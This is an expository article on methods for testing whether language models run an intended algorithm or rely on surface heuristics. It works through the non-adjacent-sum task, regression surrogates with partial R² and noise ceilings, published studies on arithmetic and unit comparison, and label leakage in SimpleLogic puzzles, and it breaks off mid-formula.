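# Testing Whether a Language Model Follows an Algorithm or a Surface Heuristic

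## What it means for a model to follow an algorithm

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. People also use these models for combinatorial tasks, where the answer is one of finitely many possible choices or arrangements. In satisfiability, the model must decide whether some way of setting variables to true or false makes a logical formula true. In subset selection, it must find the best group of items that obeys some rule, and in permutation tracking, it must work out where each object ends up after a series of swaps. An instance is one concrete case of a task, such as a particular formula. A model can get instances right by carrying out a procedure that always works or by applying a rule of thumb that usually works, and the two can look almost the same on an ordinary test.

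A small subset-selection task shows how. Take a list of non-negative numbers and choose some of them so that no two chosen numbers are neighbours in the list and the sum is as large as possible. The answer is that sum. (Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, put a version of this task to GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.) A list of thirty numbers allows 2,178,309 different choices, but nobody has to go through them. Dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem out of stored answers to smaller ones, needs a single sweep. Write $x_i$ for the i-th number and $M_i$ for the best sum available from the first i numbers alone. Then

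$$M_0 = 0, \quad M_1 = x_1, \quad M_i = \max(M_{i-1},\; M_{i-2} + x_i).$$

The best choice either skips $x_i$, for a total of $M_{i-1}$, or takes $x_i$ and skips the number just before it, for a total of $x_i + M_{i-2}$. Working from left to right on [3, 5, 4] gives 3, then 5, then max(5, 3 + 4) = 7.

The tempting shortcut is the greedy rule, which takes the largest number, strikes out its neighbours, and repeats with whatever remains. On [3, 5, 4], it takes the 5, strikes out the 3 and the 4, and returns 5.

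### Three different claims

Suppose a model answers 7 on [3, 5, 4] and gets a thousand other lists right as well. What has the tester learned?

A mathematical function assigns exactly one output to each input in its domain. Here the domain is every finite list of non-negative numbers, and the output is the largest permitted sum. The weakest claim about the model is that its answers match this function on the lists tested. A much stronger claim is that they match on the whole domain, including list lengths and number sizes that nobody tested. A third claim, about how the model produces its answers, is that it runs a particular procedure, such as the sweep above.

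The first of these does not imply the second, though people often assume it does. For example, one rule adds up the numbers in odd positions and the numbers in even positions separately, then returns the larger total. For three numbers a, b, c, this gives max(b, a + c), which is always correct. On [5, 1, 1, 5], it gives 6, but the correct answer is 10. A tester who used only lists of three would never catch the error.

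A model that computes the right function could be using any of several procedures. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) gives the recurrence in the left-to-right form above, while Dziri and colleagues start at the last number and work backwards. Trying every permitted choice would also work, but slowly. All three procedures return the same sum on every list, so correct answers, however many, cannot show which one a model uses.

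Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that turn inputs into outputs. They also borrow David Marr's distinction, from his work on vision, between what a system computes, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Their case study is about the steps. They gave Llama-3.1 models a small map of connected rooms and asked whether a given path was valid. Then they compared the sequence of room pairs that stood out in successive layers of the network with two textbook search methods. Breadth-first search looks at everything one door away before going further, while depth-first search follows one route to its end before backing up. The average share of steps that matched in order was 0.18 for breadth-first and 0.24 for depth-first. They conclude that the models' internal patterns do not align neatly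 with either method. That may well be right, but the comparison takes one search step from each layer, so it could miss a model that performs two steps in one layer.

The greedy rule is also an algorithm by the definition that Eberle and colleagues use, because it is finite, has rules, and turns inputs into outputs. *AlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, includes greedy methods as one of its categories of algorithm. So the useful contrast is between the intended algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that gives the correct answer on every instance, and everything that falls short of it.

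### Heuristics and surface statistics

A heuristic is a rule f that agrees with the correct function g on many instances but differs from it on some part of the domain. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a study of how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. They define a heuristic as a comparison rule, built on simple cues, that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input.

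Whether a rule counts as a heuristic therefore depends on the domain. The odd-and-even rule is a correct method for lists of three but only a heuristic for lists in general.

Programmers use the word "heuristic" a little differently. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the standard view that combinatorial optimization relies on heuristics because computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm solves all cases of problems such as integer programming. A heuristic is a sensible choice for such problems, but the non-adjacent sum has a fast exact method, so the greedy rule offers almost no advantage.

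A surface statistic is a quantity that one can compute from the input without solving the task, such as the length of a list, its sum, or its largest item. For a satisfiability formula, the usual example is clause density, the number of separate conditions in the formula divided by the number of variables. A statistic becomes part of a heuristic when a rule uses it to choose an answer, as in "if the clause density is high, answer that no solution exists".

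### How rarely the greedy rule fails

For three numbers a, b, c, the correct value is max(b, a + c). If b is the largest, greedy takes b and stops. Otherwise it takes the larger of a and c, then the other, for a total of a + c. So greedy is wrong exactly when b is larger than both a and c but less than their sum, as in [3, 5, 4].

Now draw the three numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. By symmetry, b is the largest with probability 1/3. For a fixed b, the pairs (a, c) whose sum stays below b fill a right triangle of area $b^2/2$, so

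$$P(b > a + c) = \int_0^1 \frac{b^2}{2}\, db = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Whenever b exceeds a + c, greedy is right and b is also the largest of the three. Subtracting these cases from the 1/3 leaves 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

A model that follows the greedy rule exactly thus scores about 83% on random lists of three numbers. Lists of four make the rule harder to expose, because the same kind of calculation gives an error rate of only 1/12, which raises the score to about 92%.

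Diagnostic instances are those on which the intended algorithm and the candidate heuristic give different answers. The greedy model scores 83% on random lists but 0% on diagnostic ones, by construction. A model that runs the correct recurrence but errs at random on one list in six scores 83% on both, so accuracy on random lists can't distinguish the two models.

The distinction matters for predicting what a model will do next. If the three numbers in the same task are drawn from between 50 and 100 instead, a + c is always at least 100, so b can never exceed it, and greedy fails every time b is the largest. Its accuracy drops from 83% to 67%, though the lists are the same length and the task is no harder. Someone who knows that the model is greedy can predict that drop and the exact wrong answer on each list, neither of which can be predicted from the 83% alone.

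### When many heuristics work together

The greedy rule is one heuristic. What if a model combines hundreds?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the neurons of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J models on two-number arithmetic and concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one rule responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, another responds to an even first number, and many such rules together raise the score of 158 above its rivals. Nikankin and colleagues don't consider this an algorithm because the rules combine in no particular order and the result is unreliable. Llama 3 8B still gets some sums wrong, whereas a genuine algorithm would in theory be robust. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adopts the same account, in which many specialized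 neurons contribute to a single prediction.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models and concluded that they use a definite algorithm, which they call the "Clock". On their account, the model represents each number as a position on several dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and also as a position along a line. It adds by turning the dials. To add 5 to 7 on the ten-mark dial, it starts at 7 and moves forward five marks to 2, the last digit of 12. This procedure can be written down and is the same for every pair of numbers. Yet on the 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Pythia 77.2%, against 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Either the two weaker models run the Clock with a lot of noise, or the Clock is only part of what they do.

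Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Modular Arithmetic*, that models solve arithmetic "not merely through heuristics" but through a structured process that puts the answer together digit by digit. They base this on their claim that separate groups of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units digits independently. Their main experiments leave a gap because they use only sums in which no column carries. On such sums, adding each column and ignoring carries always gives the right answer, even though that rule is a heuristic for addition as a whole. They studied carries separately, and only in Llama 3 8B.

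How much of this is a quarrel about words? A fair amount, as the comparison of units shows.

 

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, Sasaki and colleagues use two cues, the difference between the logarithms of the numerals and the difference between the logarithms of the unit scales. Each cue alone is a heuristic, but the sign of their equally weighted sum always gives the correct answer. Heuristics can therefore combine into a rule that is correct on the whole domain if they are weighted correctly and each cue is represented precisely enough. The models in the study were less accurate where the two cues nearly cancel, and coarse versions of the cues, such as which numeral is larger, predicted the models' preferences better than the exact margin between the quantities did. Sasaki and colleagues add that their account does not uniquely identify the mechanism inside the models.

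Without a limit on its size, a bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour, including flawless dynamic programming on every list up to some length. Saying that a model uses one therefore predicts nothing until someone names the rules and the instances on which they fail. The claim can then be tested from the model's outputs, provided the combined rules give predictably wrong answers in some region of the domain. The order in which the rules combine hardly matters for this test.

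The arithmetic results come from mostly small models released between 2021 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about systems from late 2026.

### Short answers, written steps and earlier versions of a model

A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's layers to predict the next token, a unit of text such as a word fragment or symbol. The fixed number of layers limits how much computation each pass can do, and a model that must answer immediately has very few passes in which to do the whole computation. If the model can write out its steps, it can record an intermediate result such as "best sum so far: 5", which becomes input for every later pass.

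The same model may therefore behave differently when it gives a short answer than when it writes out its reasoning. Sasaki and colleagues got their main results from short answers. They also examined the written reasoning of a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which often converted the units explicitly and correctly, though on easy comparisons it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was far larger. Eberle and colleagues warn that such text can be unrelated to the model's real reasoning, so written steps don't prove that the model followed the procedure they describe.

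Developers first train a network on general text. They often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for outputs that score well. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning being studied. If the base model already answers 5 on [3, 5, 4], the later training did not create the greedy behavior.

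### Regression and held-out R²

Regression is the standard tool for finding out which features of an input go with a model's answers. The researcher picks some features, for instance the sum s and the largest item m of each list, and looks for weights that make

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 m$$

come as close as possible to the answers y that the language model gave. These are its actual answers, including the wrong ones. A simple model fitted in this way is a surrogate model. The usual measure of its success is

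$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average answer. Say the language model answers 7, 9 and 11 on three lists and the surrogate predicts 7.5, 9 and 10.5. The squared misses add up to 0.5, the squared distances from the average add up to 8, and R² is about 0.94. A surrogate that does no better than guessing the average every time gets 0.

A regression with enough features can fit almost any set of answers by chance, so researchers compute R² on instances not used in the fitting. This held-out R² can fall below 0 if the surrogate learned only chance patterns.

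R² can be high even when a model never uses the rule being tested. Suppose a model runs the dynamic-programming recurrence correctly on random lists of three numbers between 0 and 1. If we use the greedy rule's answers to predict the model's, R² is about 0.87, because the two differ on only one list in six, and usually not by much.

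## Predicting the model's answers from simple features of the input

The greedy rule can score 0.87 on a model that never uses it, so a single R² is not enough to show that a model follows a rule. Regression is still very useful if the tester also measures how well the same features predict the correct answers and compares every score with a ceiling.

### Collecting the answers and fitting the surrogate

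The tester chooses the features before looking at any of the model's answers. For lists of three numbers, the features might be the sum, the largest number and the greedy rule's answer. Choosing early matters even with held-out lists. If the tester tries fifty sets of features and reports whichever does best on those lists, that set may have done best partly by chance, so the final comparison needs lists that the tester hasn't used to make any choice.

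Next come the model's answers. If the answer is a number, the tester can use it directly. With only two possible answers, a record of which one the model gave throws a lot away, and a log-probability margin is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt, so the tester can compute

$$m = \log P(\text{left answer}) - \log P(\text{right answer}).$$

The model may answer "left" to two prompts, with a margin of 0.1 on one and 6 on the other. Computing the margin requires access to the model's probabilities, which often means using a model with public weights.

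The tester then fits the surrogate on most of the instances and computes R² on the rest. A low score may only mean that the model's answers are erratic. Many systems pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and no function of the input can predict that randomness. Running every prompt at least twice shows how much of it there is. The noise ceiling is

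$$C = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the model's average answer from one prompt to the next and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance from run to run on the same prompt. The correlation between first-run and second-run answers is an estimate of C. Take a model that finds the best sum on random lists of three correctly but then adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its ceiling is 0.77, and even a surrogate that contained the full dynamic-programming recurrence could not beat that on single answers.

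### How well the sum predicts a perfect solver

People are most tempted to skip the step of fitting the same features to the correct answers, as if a model had given those answers. The three-number task shows why this step matters.

Draw a, b and c independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and use nothing but their sum s to predict the answer y. With a single feature and plenty of lists, R² settles at

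$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, s)^2}{\text{Var}(y)\,\text{Var}(s)},$$

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Each number has variance 1/12, so Var(s) = 1/4.

A perfect solver returns max(b, t), where t = a + c. To find its average answer, start with t, which averages 1, and add the excess b − t on the lists where b is larger. Below 1, the density of t is t itself, so for a given b the excess contributes

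$$\int_0^b (b - t)\,t\,dt = \frac{b^3}{6},$$

which averages 1/24 over all b. The mean answer is therefore 25/24. The same kind of integral gives E[y²] = 73/60 and E[ys] = 103/60, and so

$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{379}{2880}, \quad \text{Cov}(y, s) = \frac{37}{240}, \quad R^2 = \frac{1369}{1895} \approx 0.72.$$

The greedy solver returns b whenever b is the largest of the three, which changes the region of integration. Its answers have mean 1, variance 2/15 and covariance 2/15 with the sum, so

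$$R^2 = \frac{(2/15)^2}{(2/15)(1/4)} = \frac{8}{15} \approx 0.53.$$

The sum explains about 72% of the variance in a perfect solver's answers but only about 53% in the greedy solver's. Finding 72% for a model therefore wouldn't show that it relies on a surface statistic, because a perfect solver gives the same result. The greedy solver is harder to predict from the sum because its answer sometimes leaves out most of the sum. On [0.6, 0.7, 0.6], the sum is a high 1.9, but the greedy answer is 0.7.

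Other features behave in the same way:

| Predictor | R² for the perfect solver | R² for the greedy solver |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all three numbers | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Sum of the two outer numbers | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| All three numbers, each with its own weight | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Greedy answer | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The 0.89 for the greedy answer is slightly above the earlier 0.87 because a regression can also rescale the predictor. Adding the two outer numbers doesn't require solving the problem, yet their sum accounts for 92% of the variance in correct answers. Such a feature predicts any competent model's answers because it gives partial information about the correct answer, so testers also build matched instances in which it doesn't.

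If the perfect solver has the random error of 0.2 from before, the R² for the sum drops from 0.72 to 0.55, almost exactly what an error-free greedy solver would produce. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.77 corrects for this and brings back the 0.72.

### Partial R² in both directions

Since good features and correct answers overlap so much, the useful comparison is what each adds to the other. Write F for the features, g for the correct answer, and $R^2_{F+g}$ for a surrogate that has both. Then

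$$R^2_{F|g} = \frac{R^2_{F+g} - R^2_g}{1 - R^2_g}, \qquad R^2_{g|F} = \frac{R^2_{F+g} - R^2_F}{1 - R^2_F}.$$

The correct answer leaves some of the variance in the model's answers unexplained, and the left-hand formula gives the share of this remainder that the features explain. The right-hand formula swaps the features and the correct answer.

Suppose one model follows a greedy rule and another computes the correct answer, both with a random error of 0.2, and the tester's only feature is the greedy rule's answer. The feature's raw R² is similar for the two models, at 0.77 for the greedy model and 0.68 for the correct one. Partial R² separates them much more clearly. For the greedy model, the feature explains 0.27 of the variance that the correct answer leaves unexplained, and the correct answer explains none of the variance that the feature leaves. For the correct model, the reverse is true.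 The rest of the remaining variance is random error, so no predictor could do better than 0.27.

This works only if the tester has thought of the right feature. In the earlier example of a greedy model without random error, suppose the tester considers only the sum. The partial R² is 0.17 for the sum given the correct answer, and 0.81 for the correct answer given the sum. The model is following the greedy heuristic, but these values wrongly suggest that it mostly follows the intended algorithm and is slightly affected by large sums. A high partial R² for the correct answer may only mean that the tester left out the real heuristic.

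### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki and colleagues carried out most of this protocol in their study of quantities with units. They asked models which of two quantities is larger, using numerals from 0.001 to 10,000. The units came from five sets: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass. They tested five base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models further trained to follow instructions.

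With numerals $r_1, r_2$ and units of size $s_1, s_2$, the two cues described earlier add up to the correct margin:

$$Q = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

The left quantity is larger when Q is positive. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the difference in base-10 logarithms is 1.96 for the numerals and −2 for the units. Their sum, Q, is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 bins by margin and found that all seven models were less accurate when the margin was near zero.

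The surrogates predict a log-probability margin, calculated from the average log-probability per token so that longer answers are not penalized. The candidate cues come from breaking the correct margin into its parts and recombining them in different ways. Some cues use the raw parts, such as the size of the left numeral. Others compare the two numerals or the two units, and others convert both quantities to a common scale. Many cues come in several versions, which use the exact value, a set of thresholds ("is the left numeral more than ten times the right one?"), or in some cases just the sign ("is the left numeral larger?"). There are also cues for particular units and pairs of units. In all, there are 34 surrogates, including one with no features.

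The fitting method was ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, overlapping cues can take on huge weights that nearly cancel and then predict badly on new data. Sasaki and colleagues fitted each surrogate on 20,000 examples, used 1,000 more to set the strength of the penalty, and scored it on another 5,000. They also scored it separately on the test pairs with Q between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths were:

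| Features in the surrogate | Held-out R², all pairs | Held-out R², near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Thresholds on numeral and unit differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Signs of numeral and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

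The surrogate with the two signs uses only which side has the larger numeral and which side has the larger unit. It still predicts the model's answers better than the exact margin does over the whole test set, and much better near the boundary.

Sasaki and colleagues report that, given the correct margin, the partial R² is 0.634 for all the cues together and 0.439 for the two signs. They don't report the partial R² for the correct margin given the cues, but it can be calculated from their published figures. The correct margin explains only about 5% of the remaining variance given the two signs, and practically none given all the cues. Unlike in the example with the sum, the features here make the correct answer nearly redundant as a predictor. A noise ceiling isn't much of an issue, since the log-probabilities for a fixed prompt don't depend on random sampling. The wording of the prompt could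 still matter, but a second wording gave a similar partial R² for the two signs (0.48, compared with 0.44).

The pattern held across the six models with reported figures, with a partial R² for the signs between 0.35 and 0.54. It did not hold for lengths that mix metric and imperial units. For these, the two signs did worse than the correct margin over all pairs (0.703 against 0.777), and near the boundary they scored −0.060, which is worse than guessing the average. This is probably because a yard is nearly as long as a metre, so knowing which unit is larger helps little. The full set of cues still scored 0.636 near the boundary.

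### Would a saturating function of the margin close the gap?

The comparison is biased against the correct margin because the surrogates use the heuristic cues as exact values, thresholds and signs, but use the margin only as a linear term. None of the 34 surrogates includes a thresholded version of the margin or a saturating one, which would rise steeply around zero and then level off.

A model could easily behave like such a curve. A kilometre is a thousand times longer than a metre and a million times longer than a millimetre, but a model need not be twice as confident in the second comparison. In the extreme case, a flawless model has a preference of +1 whenever the left quantity is larger and −1 otherwise. If the margins are spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best straight line through those preferences has an R² of 0.75. Near the boundary, its R² is only 0.05, because the line is almost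 flat there while the preferences still jump between −1 and +1. These figures are close to the 0.690 and 0.022 in the table, so the low scores of the correct margin are not, on their own, evidence of a heuristic.

The table also suggests that the shape of the curve matters a lot. Splitting the margin into exact numeral and unit differences raises R² by only 0.022. Replacing those differences with their signs raises it by a further 0.105. Some of that second gain probably comes from levelling off, so a saturating function of the correct margin could account for part of it.

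A preference that depended only on the margin could not explain the results near the boundary, though. For example, comparing 110 cm and 130 cm each with 1.2 m gives margins of −0.04 and +0.03, so a steep curve centred on zero predicts opposite preferences. The surrogate built on signs predicts the same preference for both, because the signs are identical (larger numeral on the left, larger unit on the right). When the metric units differ this close to the boundary, the signs always point in opposite directions and give almost no information about which quantity is larger. They reveal the answer only when both quantities have the same unit. If the units are random and the numerals are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 39% of near-boundary pairs share a unit. If the model's preference depended on the margin alone, the signs could then explain at most about 0.39 of the variance there,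 but they actually explain 0.763.

This argument does not rule out another explanation. Suppose the model adds the two exact differences but gives the unit difference 10% too little weight, and its preference levels off as the sum grows. Metres and kilometres differ by 3 on the logarithmic scale, so the error is 0.3, which is larger than a true margin of 0.2. The model would then favour the larger numeral in every close comparison between metres and kilometres, as would a model that used only the signs of the differences. This is still a heuristic by the definition used here, since it gives wrong answers on part of the domain, but it is far closer to the intended algorithm than a comparison of signs. To distinguish the two, a tester could fit a saturating curve to a weighted sum of the exact differences and check how much adding the signs improves the fit.

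### Swapping the cues inside the model

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the network's internal activity using Distributed Alignment Search, a method for finding directions in that activity that correspond to a chosen variable. They ran the model on one comparison and recorded its activity at the last token of the second unit, where the effects were strongest. Then they replaced the part assigned to the numeral difference with the corresponding part from a second comparison, and the part assigned to the unit difference with one from a third. If the model uses these two variables, its answer should change to the one the new differences imply.

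For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, it did so in 88% to 96% of trials, depending on the layer and the random starting point of the search, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers tried the same procedure with three other sets of variables: the two quantities on a common scale, the four raw parts, and the numeral difference together with the separate sizes of the two units. All three beat chance but did worse than the numeral and unit differences at every layer they report. Changing the number of dimensions in the swap did not change the order.

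The swap results are good evidence that the numeral difference and the unit difference affect the model's answer, which no regression on outputs could establish. They are weaker evidence that the model uses a heuristic. Sasaki and colleagues calculated the expected answer after each swap by adding the two exact differences and taking the sign of the total, which is the correct rule. A model that compared the numerals and the units exactly and added the results would therefore pass the test perfectly without converting either quantity. The swaps are evidence against the model relying only on conversion to a common scale, but the evidence that it uses crude cues still comes from the regressions and the errors near the boundary.

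### Relative information gain

R² suits answers that are numbers on a scale. For an answer that is a category, such as a single digit, researchers can measure the same kind of dependence with entropy. The entropy H(Y) of an answer Y is its average uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Dziri and colleagues define relative information gain as

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

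The relative information gain is 0 if the input feature X gives no information about Y, and 1 if X determines Y. For example, the product of two random whole numbers is odd a quarter of the time, so whether it is odd has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the first number is even, the product must be even. If the first number is odd, the product is equally likely to be odd or even. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, and the parity of one number gives a relative information gain of 0.38. The parity of both numbers gives a gain of 1.

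Unlike a linear R², this measure picks up any kind of dependence. But the researcher has to estimate a probability for every combination of feature values, which takes a very large amount of data once there are more than a few features.

Dziri and colleagues used the task alone to predict which shortcuts a model would pick up, which corresponds to fitting features to the correct answers. For multiplication, they found that the first digit or two of the product depends strongly on the first digit or two of each factor, and that the last digits of the product depend only on the last digits of the factors. They then found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did pick up these patterns. The models often got the outer digits, the number of trailing zeros and the order of magnitude right while getting the whole product wrong, whether or not they wrote out their steps.

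The last-digit pattern is weaker evidence of a heuristic than the first-digit pattern. Long multiplication also computes the last digit of 7 × 49 from 7 × 9 = 63, so a model that gets the final 3 right may be following the algorithm. Guessing the first digit of a product from the first digits of the factors is a heuristic, and it gives the same first digit for 30 × 30 = 900 and 39 × 39 = 1,521.

Dziri and colleagues also applied the measure to the non-adjacent sum, using whole numbers from −5 to 5 and asking the model to mark each number as chosen or not. The first number alone gave a relative information gain of about 0.69 for whether it belonged in the answer, compared with roughly 0.5 for numbers in the middle. Including both neighbours raised the figure for a middle number to about 0.8. They predicted from this that the first choice would be the easiest for a model, and it was for every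 model they analysed. GPT-4's accuracy on the last number was also among its highest, as expected from the measure.

The prediction succeeded, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A number at the end of the list has only one neighbour, so there are fewer ways to get it wrong. A model that ran the full recurrence with occasional errors might well show the same pattern. The results also date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how models of late 2026 would do on such short lists.

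### The same method applied to choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used a surrogate on questions that have no correct answer. They gave models two options, each with four attributes at a low, medium or high level. In one version, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one with the better five-year outcome for patients. The other versions were about public policy and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

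The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For every model setting and every theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a probability instead of a number on a scale:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage over B on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and the weight $\beta_f$ measures how much that attribute affects the choice. They fitted the weights on 400 problems and tested them on another 100. Each problem appeared in four layouts, which combined two attribute orders with both option positions, and the language model answered each layout three times.

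The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' individual choices on the test problems. Two baseline rules required no fitting. Adding up the advantages with equal weights predicted 69.2%, and counting which option was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. Like the correct answer in the other studies, these baselines keep a fairly high score from being mistaken for a discovery. The fitted weights beat equal weights by about 11 points, and at most that difference is evidence that the models weigh some attributes more than others.

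The repeated answers also provide an estimate of the highest accuracy that a rule ignoring the layout could reach. Two answers from the same model to the same problem, across layouts and runs, agreed 73.3% of the time. If a fraction p of the answers to a problem go to the more popular option, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.733 when p = 0.84. Such a rule could therefore match at most about 84% of individual choices, and less if some problems divide the model more than others. The four weights matched 80.4%, which is close to that limit. Freedman and Toni also tried a smoothed lookup table, which can treat every combination of advantages as a separate case, and it reached only 80.6%.

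The surrogate fit some models much better than others. It predicted 89% of GPT-5-mini's choices on policy but only about 65% of those made by Ministral-3-14B with reasoning. Ministral may be more erratic, or it may use something the four weights can't express. A separate noise ceiling for each model would help to tell which.

Freedman and Toni also asked the models to name the attribute that mattered most. The models named the attribute with the largest contribution in the surrogate 61.0% of the time. When the model and the surrogate disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the prompt to see whether the choice changed, a causal test that doesn't require looking inside the model. In 314 such cases, drawn from three combinations of model and theme, removing the surrogate's top attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

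## Statistics that give the correct answer away, and matched instances that remove them

In the three-number task, the sum of the two outer numbers accounts for 92% of the variance in the correct answers. Drawing the lists differently would change that figure but would rarely remove the connection. Adding a non-negative number anywhere in a list can't lower the best sum, because every earlier choice remains available. Raising a number can't lower it either. Longer lists and larger totals therefore usually go with larger answers.

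The effect is easy to measure when the task is a yes-or-no question about whether non-adjacent numbers in a list can add up to at least 1. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the share of lists with the answer "yes" rises quickly with list length.

| Numbers in the list | Share with the answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 93% |

For four numbers a, b, c, d, the answer is "no" when a + c, a + d and b + d all stay below 1. Given a and d, this leaves a range of 1 − a for c and 1 − d for b, so

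$$P(\text{no}) = \int_0^1 \int_0^{1-a} (1-a)(1-d)\; dd\, da = \frac{5}{24}.$$

On a test with equal numbers of lists of each length, a rule that gives "no" for lists of two items and "yes" for longer lists is right 81% of the time just by counting the items.

Label leakage means that a surface statistic of an instance predicts its label, the correct answer. In many datasets, leakage comes from careless collection, but in combinatorial tasks it often comes from the task itself. Adding a rule to a logic puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer, and adding a condition to a satisfiability formula can remove solutions but never add any. Unless the dataset's designers deliberately cancel these effects, counting rules or conditions will usually predict the label better than chance.

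### SimpleLogic

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied label leakage in a small class of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts ("Alice is tender"), some rules ("if tender, then homely") and a query, and the model must decide whether the query follows. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't matter, and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The deepest puzzles need six steps of reasoning.

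The intended algorithm, forward chaining, starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the weights of BERT, an early language model, by hand to show that it can represent this algorithm. The first layer puts the text into a usable form, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. The hand-built BERT solved every puzzle that took up to ten steps, so a trained BERT's failure on these puzzles can't be explained by the network being too small.

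They then trained ordinary BERT models on two kinds of random puzzles. In the rule-priority method, a program draws the facts and rules first and then works out which adjectives follow. In the label-priority method, it first decides which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with this. Both methods can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. Each supplied 560,000 puzzles, with the same number at every depth. The accuracies, in percent, were:

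| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works the same way on both kinds of puzzle, yet the model trained on rule-priority puzzles falls to 57.3% at depth six on label-priority puzzles, where guessing would give 50%. The model in the last row does worse at depth two than at depth six, although a model that ran forward chaining with occasional slips should do worst on the longest chains. Training on a mixture of the two kinds didn't solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% at depth six on the mixture but 55.2% on a slightly altered label-priority set, in which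 more of the statements had several possible proofs.

The number of rules is one feature that BERT could have picked up. Among rule-priority puzzles, 49.9% of the queries are provable when there are 38 rules, compared with 92.7% when there are 80. Another feature is the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

To test whether BERT relied on the rule count, Zhang, Li and colleagues built a balanced rule-priority set in which half the queries at each rule count up to 80 are provable. A BERT trained on ordinary rule-priority puzzles dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth six when tested on this set. The balanced puzzles are probably somewhat harder, since even a BERT trained on them did worse on them than on the ordinary ones (94.4% against 97.0%), so the paper's claim that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop is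 a little too strong. The label-priority test gives better evidence. Balancing its training set raised accuracy at depth six from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the model must have learned something different once the rule count stopped being useful.

Why not balance every such feature? Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some feature value have provable queries, with p above one half. A balanced set can keep only 2(1 − p) of them, so to end up with as many as before, the researcher has to generate

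$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

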